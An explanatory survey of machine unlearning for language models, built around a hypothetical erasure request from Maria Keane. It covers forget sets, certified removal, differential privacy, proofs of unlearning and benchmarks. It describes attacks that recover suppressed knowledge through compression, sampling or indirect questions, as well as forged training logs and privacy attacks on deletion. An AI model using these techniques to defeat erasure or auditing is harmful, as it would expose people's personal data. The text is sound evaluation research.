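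When the request also included facts the model had never seen, unlearning did more damage to the model's answers about other people. The score for the requested answers fell only slightly further, to 0.292, but the score for unrelated authors fell to 0.412. The gradients for unseen facts overlapped heavily with those for other people's facts, probably because the model had nothing specific to that author to unlearn. Gradient ascent is crude and did a lot of damage even without the unseen facts, so the effect may be smaller with better methods. Still, a claimant who lists everything to be safe could make the model worse at answering questions about other people.

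Kim and colleagues therefore get the list from the model. Their program prompts it with questions about a person, splits the answers into single facts, follows up with more questions and drops any claim that the model doesn't repeat consistently. False claims stay on the list if the model produces them consistently, so this approach could catch the two false statements about Keane, which no search of the training set would find. But in the main test, 54% of the resulting forget set concerned things the model had never learned, compared with 91% for a simpler method that asked for questions and answers in one go.

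### Five mismatches

Even a perfect forget set might not give Keane what she wants. Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between people's goals for unlearning and what its methods do:

- Suppressing outputs is not a replacement for removing training data.
- Removing training data doesn't guarantee meaningful suppression of outputs.
- Models are not equivalent to their outputs.
- Models are not equivalent to the uses that people make of their outputs.
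- Unlearning can have unintended consequences.

Whether suppression can replace removal depends on why Keane is complaining. A filter on her phone number may be enough if she wants strangers to stop ringing her at home, but it isn't enough if she objects because the developer had no right to use her posts.

Bogen and colleagues show that removal doesn't guarantee suppression, using the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model produces a recognisable Mickey on request. It learned the character from personal photographs, such as those taken by visitors to Disney World, who could license their photographs but not Disney's character.

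CommonCanvas learned Mickey from images in its training data, so the example is mainly about finding the material. A forget set of official Disney pictures would miss the holiday photographs, much as the search for Keane's name misses the articles about the town's only locksmith. It is just as easy to remove too much. To stop a model from drawing anything too similar to Mickey, a developer might have to make it forget other cartoon mice, which infringe nobody's copyright.

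Bogen and colleagues also point out that a model could generate a deleted phone number from what it has learned about other phone numbers. This is less of a worry for Keane, because a model that picked seven digits at random would produce her number on average once in ten million tries, and the user wouldn't know it was hers.

The difference between a model and its outputs is a more serious problem. Suppose the developer in Keane's case removes all 68 documents and retrains, but the training set still includes many people who resemble her. A user could still enter her age, trade and town and get a plausible guess about her back trouble. As in the earlier example of the nurse in Leeds, there would be nothing left to remove. An earlier version of the French guidance, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), made the user responsible for personal data that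 a system infers from a prompt in this way.

How people use a model's outputs matters less for erasure. A burglar could ask a chatbot when Keane's shop is open, but Keane wants customers to know her hours, and nobody would expect a duty to erase to prevent burglary. When Bogen and colleagues discuss how outputs are used, they are more concerned with dangerous capabilities. For example, a harmless detail of one chemical reaction might be all that someone needs to make a toxic molecule.

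Unintended consequences are almost certain in Keane's case, because three quarters of the documents that name her are also about someone else.

### What has to stay

Suppose Keane once accused her former landlord of fraud and a court dismissed the claim. A forget set could include the court's ruling but miss an article that reports the accusation and calls her only "the town's only locksmith". After retraining, the model would have been trained on the accusation but not on its dismissal. The landlord has no obvious right to be in a training set, but he has an interest in what people learn about him from a model, and Keane's request would have made the model's answers about him less accurate.

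A developer could limit the damage by deleting sentences instead of whole documents. This works for a directory page, where each locksmith has a separate entry, but not for a sentence such as "Keane trained Sam Dunne". Replacing Keane's name with a blank would keep the fact about Dunne, but anyone who knows the town could still identify Keane. Photographs raise the same problem, and Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the claimant is only in the background.

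Genetic data may be the hardest to divide between people. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* describes two siblings, one who consents to the use of their DNA and one who asks for deletion. Because the siblings share much of their DNA, the first sibling's data still allows inferences about the second. Fully honouring the deletion request would mean overriding the first sibling's consent.

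Deletion can expose people who never asked for it. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data whenever the deletion method meets a standard that perfect retraining also meets. For example, an attacker could add several fake low salaries to a survey and then have them deleted one at a time. As the published median rises, it reveals other people's salaries. It is unclear how practical such attacks would be against a large language model, where one person's data changes the outputs much less.

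Article 17's exception for freedom of expression could also protect some of the news reports. A newspaper can rely on the exception more easily than a developer, which would have to explain why informing the public requires it to keep a particular article in a training set. The developer would also have to consider each article separately, because a report of a recent fraud trial raises different issues from a twenty-year-old item about a parking fine.

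Search engines already make such decisions. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to delist web addresses, according to figures that Staufer cites. Nearly half fall into categories where it approves between 3.4% and 34.4% of requests, including professional information, wrongdoing and content that the person wrote. For more sensitive categories, such as home addresses and sexual orientation, it approves between 48.2% and 96.8%. By these standards, Keane would have a good chance of getting her address removed but a poor chance with her own posts, which she can identify most easily. The comparison is imperfect because a delisted page stays online and can appear in other searches, whereas removing information from a model affects every question about that information.

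### Keeping data in order to remove it

To keep Keane out of the next model, a developer has to recognise her when it collects web pages again. It therefore needs a list with her name, its common misspellings, her username and perhaps her address. This list is a more organised record of her than anything in the original training set. Bogen and colleagues mention an example from social media. To stop the spread of intimate images shared without consent, Facebook asked the victims to upload the images so that it could find copies.

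CNIL reduces the risk by allowing developers to use the details that claimants supply only to handle their rights requests. It also recommends output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that CNIL prefers general rules to simple blacklists of names. A rule against giving out any private individual's home address needs no entry for Keane. But it would also block addresses that people are happy to publish, and someone would still have to decide who counts as a private individual.

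Some unlearning methods require the developer to keep the documents themselves for a while. Gradient ascent, for example, calculates its slopes from the text it is meant to remove. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) objects that this prolongs the risk to the people concerned, and proposes saving substitute information during training so that the developer can delete the raw data immediately. The developer still has to keep something, because a method can't remove the influence of data it has no information about.

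A developer that has already deleted its training set may be unable to reproduce the model it would get by retraining without the documents to forget. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers two training sets that both contain those documents and happen to produce the same model. A method that has only the model and the documents gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same result. But retraining without the documents could produce a different model from each training set, and the method can't match both. To avoid this, the original model would have to store more information about its training data, which a privacy regulator is unlikely to want.

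### Do the boundaries need to be exact?

Lawyers can fairly answer some of these difficulties by pointing out that legal boundaries are rarely exact. Courts use no formula to decide whether two songs are substantially similar. In large lawsuits, the parties often search millions of emails with agreed keywords, knowing that they will miss some relevant messages. In a 2019 case about delisting, the EU Court of Justice required Google to use measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" searchers in the EU from reaching the links. A name search that finds 56 of the 68 documents about Keane might be acceptable by such standards.

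Bogen and colleagues expect something similar for AI. A judge or regulator could require a developer to make its best efforts to remove specific data and suppress related outputs, but not impose massive fines if the model still produced something close. Compliance would then depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable steps.

This is a strong reply to the complaint that no forget set can be perfect, but it is less convincing when people disagree about what the forget set is for. The 18 documents, 75 documents and 40 facts are three different lists, not approximations of the same one, and a developer could search carefully for any of them while ignoring what Keane wanted. Courts normally settle such questions by looking at the individual case, but a developer with thousands of requests will settle most of them with a program that nobody outside the company has seen.

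Mistakes are also harder to correct in a model. An employee can delete another document Keane finds in a newspaper's online archive that afternoon, but if she finds one in the training data after the developer has retrained, the developer must retrain again or leave the document's influence in the model until the next scheduled training run.

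## Which definitions of forgetting can be proved?

Suppose the developer chooses the 68 documents about Maria Keane as its forget set, runs an unlearning method and tells her that the model has forgotten them. Nobody can check that claim without a definition of forgetting. The three main formal definitions are based on retraining from scratch, certified removal and differential privacy. All three concern pieces of training data, not people, works or facts, so a developer could satisfy one without doing what Keane asked.

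### Equality with a retrained model

The strictest definition compares the altered model with what the developer would get by retraining without the forget set. Since no two retraining runs produce the same model, the definition has to compare probabilities. Let D be the training set, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

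P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) = P(A(D without F) ∈ S)

S could be all the models that answer "Cork" when someone asks where Keane was born. If 5% of retrained models would correctly guess "Cork", then 5% of unlearned models must give that answer too. The two percentages must also match for every other S, and Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

Researchers who work on language models often use a weaker definition. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares only the probabilities that the two models give to outputs, with the goal of making the difference as small as possible. A developer could pursue that goal by adding a hidden instruction to each prompt, without changing the parameters, so this definition doesn't distinguish removing information from suppressing it.

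Retraining from scratch satisfies the exact definition automatically. Other methods are hard to check against it, because the check compares their output with a retrained model, and a developer that already had one wouldn't need to unlearn anything. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls such definitions "generally not auditable" and proposes a test of statistical independence instead.

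The definition also requires a forget set, F, and a request to erase a fact doesn't specify one. For "Keane was born in Cork", F could be the interview, every document that states the fact, or every document that implies it. Each choice leads to a different retrained model. A developer could therefore unlearn the interview exactly and leave the fact in the model.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the equality by allowing a small, stated difference. In the general form, for every S,

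P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without F) ∈ S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Suppose 1% of retrained models would have some property, and δ is negligible. With ε = 0.1, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models can have it. With ε = 2 the limit is 7.4%. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so every unlearned model could have the property and the certificate would still be valid. The word "certified" therefore means little without the two numbers.

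Requiring the unlearned parameters to be close to the retrained ones is not enough, as Guo and colleagues show with a linear model. Suppose Keane's record is the only one that contains the word "locksmith", and the model has one parameter for that word. If the model were retrained without her record, that parameter would be exactly zero. If unlearning leaves it at 0.0001, the value is very close to the right one, but anyone who sees it knows that the training data included a locksmith. Certified removal rules this out, because S can be the set of models in which that parameter isn't zero.

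The main advantage of a certificate is that it covers every S, and therefore every test anyone could run on the model, including tests not yet invented, whereas behavioural tests cover only the prompts and attacks that someone tried. But a certificate still compares the model with a retrained one. If the forget set missed ten copies of the interview and a retrained model would therefore reproduce it, a certified model may reproduce it too.

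A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the model is useful. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows comparison with any procedure that never uses the forget set, so a method that replaced every model with random numbers would meet the definition perfectly.

Guo and colleagues defined certified removal for one training example at a time. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a later version that covers any subset of the training data. This helps Keane, because one certificate can then cover all 68 documents at the same ε, provided someone has listed them.

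### Why few certificates reach large models

The method that Guo and colleagues developed works for linear models such as logistic regression, a standard technique for sorting items into two groups. For these models, the loss is convex: plotted against the parameters, it has the shape of a bowl, and training ends at the single lowest point. Removing an example moves the lowest point slightly. The method estimates the new position from the slope and curvature at the old one:

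w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the old set of parameters, Δ is the removed example's contribution to the slopes, and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The estimate is slightly wrong, and the error could reveal something about the removed example. The researchers therefore prove an upper limit on the error and add enough random noise to the original training to hide an error of that size.

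For logistic regression with suitably scaled data, the limit on the leftover slope is 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the parameters small. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01. The limit grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a developer that keeps receiving requests will eventually have to retrain.

Little of this carries over to a large language model. Its loss has many minima, so there is no single one to aim for, and H may not have an inverse. With a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. The estimate is also reliable only for small changes to the parameters, and removing thousands of documents at once probably requires larger ones.

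Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that adds a constant to the curvature so that the loss behaves like a bowl near the current parameters. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows the old and new models to be far apart but still needs a convex penalty, and its working example again uses linear models. Other certificates for neural networks require a smooth loss or a unique best model. According to Koloskova and colleagues, requiring a unique best model excludes virtually all practical networks.

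Koloskova and colleagues' method requires no assumptions about the loss, and developers can apply it to an existing model. It first shrinks the parameters, if necessary, until their overall length is at most C₀. It then continues training on only the retained data, capping the size of the gradients and adding random noise at every step. Each step blurs any remaining trace of the forget set, and the proof establishes how much blurring is enough.

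The difficulty is the amount of noise required. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps, their basic formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.64 C₀ on every parameter at every step, even with a well-chosen step size. In a model with a million parameters, a typical parameter is no larger than 0.001 C₀. The researchers use a tighter formula in practice, and training on the retained data repairs some of the damage, but the noise becomes larger relative to the parameters as models grow. A follow-up, *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), aims to reduce the damage by adding noise to different parts of the model in turn.

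Another option is to certify only a small part of a large model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* with a simple final layer on top of a frozen model with three billion parameters. A certificate for the final layer would not cover anything the frozen model had learned from Keane's interview.

Zhao and colleagues are mainly concerned with rounding. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the errors build up over many deletions. A service's stored equations can drift away from the ones that retraining would use, so even solving them perfectly may not produce the retrained layer. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the distance between the layer about to be released and its retrained equivalent. If the limit is too high, the developer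 has to repair the layer or withhold it.

Outsiders can sometimes disprove a claimed ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeatedly trained models on images or Shakespeare's text, each time including a random half of a set of candidate batches and then unlearning that half. A program then guessed which batches each model had seen, and its accuracy gave a lower bound on ε. The bound was very small for certified methods, but it frequently exceeded 50 for common methods without certificates, such as gradient ascent. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, a guarantee at that level would be worthless. This kind of audit requires training many models, and passing it doesn't prove that a certificate is true.

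### Differential privacy and its unit

Certified removal begins when someone asks for it. Differential privacy limits the influence of every unit of data during the original training, before anyone knows who will ask. A training procedure A satisfies it if, for every S and every two training sets D and D′ that differ in one unit,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Guo and colleagues point out that a developer that has trained this way can satisfy certified removal of one unit by doing nothing. The reverse isn't true. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) explain in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that certified removal needs less noise because it only compares models based on the same retained data. To answer an erasure request, the developer would still have to delete Keane's documents from the training set and persuade a regulator that a small, bounded influence on the model counts as erasure.

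To train with differential privacy, developers change the ordinary training step in two ways:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/n) · (Σ clip(∇L(xᵢ, θₜ)) + noise)

Clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed threshold, which limits how far any single unit can move the parameters. The noise then hides whether a particular unit was in the training data.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025), the development team's report, gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Adding one sequence to the training data can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny added probability, δ.

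Sequences don't correspond one-to-one with documents, let alone with people. The team's software packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It could also include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three, and each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. If Keane's interview were 3,000 tokens long, even one copy would take up at least three sequences.

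A general rule extends the guarantee to a group of k sequences. It replaces ε with kε, and δ with k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. For VaultGemma's values, this gives:

| Sequences about one person (k) | kε | Largest factor, e^(kε) | New δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.00013 |
| 11 | 22 | 3.6 billion | 0.59 |
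| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 4.7 |

No probability can exceed 1, so at k = 12 the bound guarantees nothing. It is already very weak at k = 5, where an outcome with a 1 in 20,000 chance without the person's data could become certain with it. If VaultGemma's training data had included eleven copies of Keane's interview in eleven sequences, a single repeat would have brought the total to twelve. All 68 documents about her would probably have taken up at least 68 sequences.

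The general rule gives a pessimistic estimate because it uses only the two published numbers. Calculating the effect of k sequences directly from the noise and the sampling might well give a better result. A developer could also choose a larger unit, such as everything that one account posted, if it knew which sequences belonged together. For web text about Keane by many writers, the developer would first have to find all the sequences about her, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

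VaultGemma did better in testing than one might expect from these bounds. The team ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of training text and found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text. Because the samples were random, this is good evidence about ordinary passages but weak evidence about a text that appears hundreds of times.

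Privacy also made the model less knowledgeable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap in factual accuracy. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. The models also differ in training data and design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But some loss is unavoidable, because a model that can hardly learn from a few sequences can't learn facts that only a few sequences contain, whether about Keane's birthplace or the length of a minor river.

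### The same parameters from different data

Certified removal and differential privacy are properties of a procedure. Both compare the probabilities of producing different models, which can't be determined from the single model a developer releases. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's parameters alone can't establish whether a given example was used, because training can reach the same parameters with or without it.

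Their argument starts from the fact that each training step depends only on the average of the slopes in a batch. Suppose that, for some parameter, the slope from Keane's interview is 1 and the slope from a recipe is 3. Two weather reports with slopes of 2 each would change the parameter by exactly the same amount. Matching billions of parameters at once is much harder, but large batches make close matches more likely. The chance that a batch's average lies at least r away from the overall average is at most

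σ² / (b · r²)

where b is the number of examples in the batch and σ² measures how much the slopes vary between examples. With a large enough b, nearly all batches produce almost the same step, whether or not they contain the interview.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they generated many random batches without it and picked the batch that best reproduced the original step. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting parameters differed from the originals by only about 10⁻⁶.

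If the same parameters can come from training with or without the interview, inspecting them can't prove that the developer left it out. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only prove that it followed a suitable procedure, and that someone has to audit that procedure. They also apply this to certified methods, because a certificate is no use if the developer ran a different procedure.

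Other researchers have questioned whether this result holds in practice. A dishonest developer could fake a training log with substitute batches, but *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that the substitutes leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal differences between computers. A verifier who knows the size of those differences would notice. Exact substitutes may exist in theory, but ones that are valid training examples, such as images with permitted pixel values, are hard to find. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, someone who picks examples at random has a vanishingly small chance of finding a substitute.

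These objections make training logs more trustworthy, but they don't help someone who has only the finished parameters and so has no steps to recompute. They also matter less for text that exists in several copies. If Keane asks a developer to remove one copy of her interview, an identical copy from another website can be substituted for it without producing any error.

### Proofs of training and unlearning

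The simplest way to make a procedure auditable is to keep a log, known as a proof of learning. The developer saves the parameters at regular intervals, along with the batches and settings it used between saves. A verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that the results match the saved parameters. A match shows that the logged data could have produced the model.

Logs take up a lot of storage. A thousand saved versions of a model with 70 billion parameters would need 140 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Checking the logs also requires giving the verifier the parameters, which are a trade secret, and the training data, which includes other people's personal data.

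A zero-knowledge proof avoids that exposure by letting a developer prove a statement without revealing anything else. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to unlearning. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the dataset and the model without revealing them. When a removal request arrives, the developer excludes the relevant data using a list of bits, one for each unit of data, then retrains and publishes a commitment to the new model. The developer then proves that the prescribed training on the remaining data produced that model. A unit can be a whole example, a category, or part of an example, such as the pixels that show a face.

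Even with such a proof, the developer could choose batches of retained examples that reproduce the old training steps, which would keep the new model close to the old one. Wang and colleagues therefore have a publicly verifiable random process choose the batches. Random selection doesn't help with duplicates, because a copy of the removed example has the same effect whenever it is selected. They therefore also require a proof that compares the effect of each example in a batch with that of the removed data and flags any that are too similar. Someone then has to decide what to do about the flagged examples, which may belong to other people.

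Proving the full training process of a large language model in this way still takes far too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls it "prohibitively expensive" and offers a less demanding proof that a committed model has a certain loss on text that an auditor chooses. For the operations it covers, generating this proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second.

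VaultGemma's training processed about 52 billion sequences. If a proof took 41 seconds per sequence, proving the loss calculations alone would take about 67,000 years of computing, excluding the gradients and updates.

The less demanding proof could still be useful to Keane. A developer could prove, without handing over the parameters, that its model predicts her interview no better than similar text it has never seen. But this would only describe the model's behaviour on one text. It would not show that the developer had removed the interview's influence, or that the model would not give her birthplace in different words.

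Proofs about the process also need preparation. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) note in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that such proofs depend on signals planted before training, stored records or special infrastructure, which ordinary AI services lack. A developer that made no cryptographic commitment to its dataset before Keane's request can't later prove what was in it.

Even with every commitment in place, Keane would have trouble using the system that Wang and colleagues propose. They assume that each person has supplied a dataset to the developer and can tell it which entries to remove. Keane supplied nothing and can't list the entries about her. The developer could prove that it switched off entries 4,071 to 4,088 and retrained correctly, but she couldn't tell from the proof whether those were the right entries or whether there were fifty more.

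## What do tests of altered models show?

A developer that can't afford to retrain its model, and can't get a usable certificate for it, can still alter the model and test the result. Researchers call this approximate unlearning, and most published unlearning methods for language models are of this kind. Maria Keane would want to know what the method changed and what the test measured before accepting a good score as evidence of erasure.

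### How the methods alter a model

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set. If it runs too long, the model stops producing sensible text, so developers usually add a retain set, a sample of material that the model should handle as before. In the version that Ren and colleagues describe, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

−L(forget set) + λ · L(retain set)

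L is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets how much the retained material counts. If the forget set is Keane's interview, training makes the model less likely to produce the interview's sentences. The formula doesn't refer to Keane or Cork, so the model may still give her birthplace when asked.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique that trains chatbots to prefer one answer to another. It treats every text in the forget set as a rejected answer. The push is in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but with a brake:

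w = 2pᵝ / (pᵝ + p₀ᵝ)

Here w is the strength of the push, p is the text's current probability, p₀ is its probability in the original model, and β is a setting. At the start, w is 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.2 once the text is a ninth as likely as before. Weakening the push protects the rest of the model. But w depends only on the probability of the listed text, so the push weakens even if the model can still state the same facts in other words.

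Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. Training minimises

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retained text) − h₀(retained text)‖²

where h is the list of intermediate numbers in a chosen layer, h₀ is the same list in the original model, u is a random direction, and c and α are settings. Text from the forget set now produces something close to noise in that layer, and the layers after it have little to work with. Other methods simply train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.

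Ren and colleagues classify RMU and refusal training as suppression, because their designs allow the information to stay in the model. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but cite growing evidence that these work like suppression too. One likely reason is that the changes to the model have to be small. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that developers keep the training short, often a single pass for RMU, because longer training can ruin the model. Such short training may not remove much of the information.

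Small changes add up when requests arrive one after another. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama 3 8B. Removing the whole forget set at once did little harm, but after only 25 successive requests the model's accuracy dropped sharply on retained material too. Their method, which skips redundant text and updates only the most relevant layers, preserved the model's abilities through hundreds of requests.

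### Three benchmarks and their units

Researchers usually compare methods on three benchmarks, all from 2024.

| Benchmark | Material | Unit it measures |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each | Facts in listed examples |
| MUSE | Harry Potter books and BBC news articles | Passages, facts, and whether examples were in the training data |
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | A capability, through facts that stand in for it |

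TOFU tests forgetting with invented authors, so no model can have read about them beforehand. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and another on only those it should keep. The second copy stands in for the retrained model that real developers lack, and a statistical test checks whether the altered model's answers can be distinguished from the second copy's. The methods available in 2024 did badly. Later methods do better, but their ranking depends on how they are scored. In comparisons summarised in a survey by Xu and colleagues, a variant of NPO called SimNPO had the best balance of forgetting, privacy and general ability. When privacy was left out, gradient ascent with a retain set ranked ahead of it. That method suppressed the invented authors even more than the model that never saw them did. Such overshooting is a privacy problem because if a model gives Keane's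 interview a far lower probability than comparable unseen text, an outsider can infer that the interview was on a forget list.

MUSE has six criteria. The first two are whether the model can continue passages from the work word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. The third, privacy leakage, is whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data. The others are whether the model keeps its general abilities, whether the method still works on larger forget sets, and whether it still works after repeated requests. A newspaper would care most about the first criterion and Keane about the second, and a method can pass one and fail the other.

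WMDP measures accuracy on questions with four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes a recent method called ReGLU, which lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on biology and cybersecurity to 35.1% while keeping at least 95% of its score on a general knowledge test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they also used a subset of 868 questions that left out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. Even a perfect version of the test would only measure how well a model answers exam questions, and a dangerous project takes more than that.

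*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) compared twelve methods on all three benchmarks. Besides scoring answers, it measured how sensitive the model's loss on a given text is to each parameter, and how much unlearning changed that sensitivity. On TOFU and on MUSE's news articles, most methods hardly changed it. On MUSE's books, NPO changed it by 13.29% for the Harry Potter text and by only 0.03% for related text that the model was supposed to keep.

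They explain the difference by separating "untraining", which removes the effect of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes a broader concept or behaviour. TOFU is mostly about untraining, because the model learned about the authors in a brief final round of training, which may take only a slight change to undo. An almost unchanged model could therefore have lost the examples or lost nothing, and the sensitivity measure doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

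Side effects were larger on WMDP, which tests unlearning in the broader sense. RMU reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 48% on the hazardous questions, but also by 28% on ordinary questions about virology, college biology and computer security. Gradient ascent brought the hazardous score down to chance by ruining the model. Its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose about a thousandfold.

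### A sample of the list gives the same score

Pal and colleagues ran two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on random samples of the forget set. On the WMDP and MUSE benchmarks, using 5% of the set matched the result of using all of it, as long as training ran longer. With 1% of the WMDP biology set, RMU needed more than 70 passes instead of one. Keywords from the forget set alone accounted for much of the effect.

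These scores therefore can't show that a method removed the influence of each listed document. For Keane, 5% would be three or four of her 68 documents. A developer could process only those and report the same score.

A sample may not be enough for a developer, however. Pal and colleagues found that models altered with a sample may be easier to retrain on the missing material. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with invented authors, the model retained facts that the request left out about as well as facts about unrelated people. A broad topic with its own vocabulary is probably easier to disrupt with a few examples than the scattered facts of one person's life.

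### Bringing the information back

An altered model that has really lost information should have to relearn it from scratch. Ataee and Triantafillou briefly trained their altered Llama models on the hazardous material. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a model altered with a variant called Adaptive RMU regained 30. Their figures imply that the original model scored about 56%, so both had recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The models that gradient ascent had wrecked regained about one point at most. A developer could present that as resistance to relearning, although these models would be useless for other purposes.

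Relearning tests need a control, because any model can learn Keane's birthplace from a text that states it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that process both text and images, counts recovery as evidence only if it is faster than in a model that never saw the data and gets the same extra training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes such a comparison for TOFU. Models altered by gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training quickly relearned the information about the invented authors, while a retrained model was slower. Models altered by the paper's own method fell in between.

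Compression is stronger evidence because it adds no information. Companies often round a model's parameters so that each takes fewer bits to store, which makes the model cheaper to run. Suppose the rounded values are multiples of 0.01, and unlearning has moved a parameter from 0.0312 to 0.0334. Both round to 0.03, so the change is lost. If enough parameters round to the same values as they would have before unlearning, the model gives its old answers again.

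*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to recover suppressed answers without further training. The first compresses the model, the second chooses at random among likely tokens, as chatbots usually do, and the third repeats the important words in the question. The table shows the share of successfully suppressed answers that came back in Llama 3.1 8B when the questions were direct.

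| Method | Random sampling | Compression | Repeated key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4% | 85.7% | 51.9% |
| NPO | 49.2% | 82.3% | 30.9% |
| RMU | 73.5% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| PALU | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.9% |

PALU, a 2026 method that acts on the first tokens of an answer, looks much better than the others, but it halved this model's score on reasoning problems. On the larger Qwen3 14B, about half of the suppressed answers came back after compression. Compression undoes the effects of many methods, but not all. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method's effect on WMDP survived compression to 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. The method in *FIT to Forget* also held up better than competing methods against both compression and relearning.

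Indirect questions cause a different problem. A model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality and still name the continent that his country is on. Qian and colleagues wrote questions with six logical structures and measured how much of the original accuracy each method had eliminated:

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

On Llama 3.1 8B, one method had an elimination rate of 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together, but only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from something false. Another method made the model more accurate than before on some indirect questions. Suppressed answers also tended to return more often for multi-step questions than for direct ones.

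Some of these answers may be guesses. The scores compare the altered model with the original, not with a model that never learned the facts. Anyone might place a man called Louis Joseph in Europe from his name alone, and a model that has lost a fact can guess it more easily when the question rules out most of the alternatives. Guessing is less likely to explain the results for compression, because rounding the altered model gives it no new information to guess from.

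### Was the text in the training data?

Keane could ask whether the developer trained the model on her interview, rather than what the model can say about her. Membership inference tries to answer this from the model's behaviour. The strongest methods train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this for models with up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using more than 20 billion tokens for the reference models. Keane could hardly do the same, and Hayes and colleagues describe as brittle the methods that need less computation, which look only at the probabilities that the model gives to the text.

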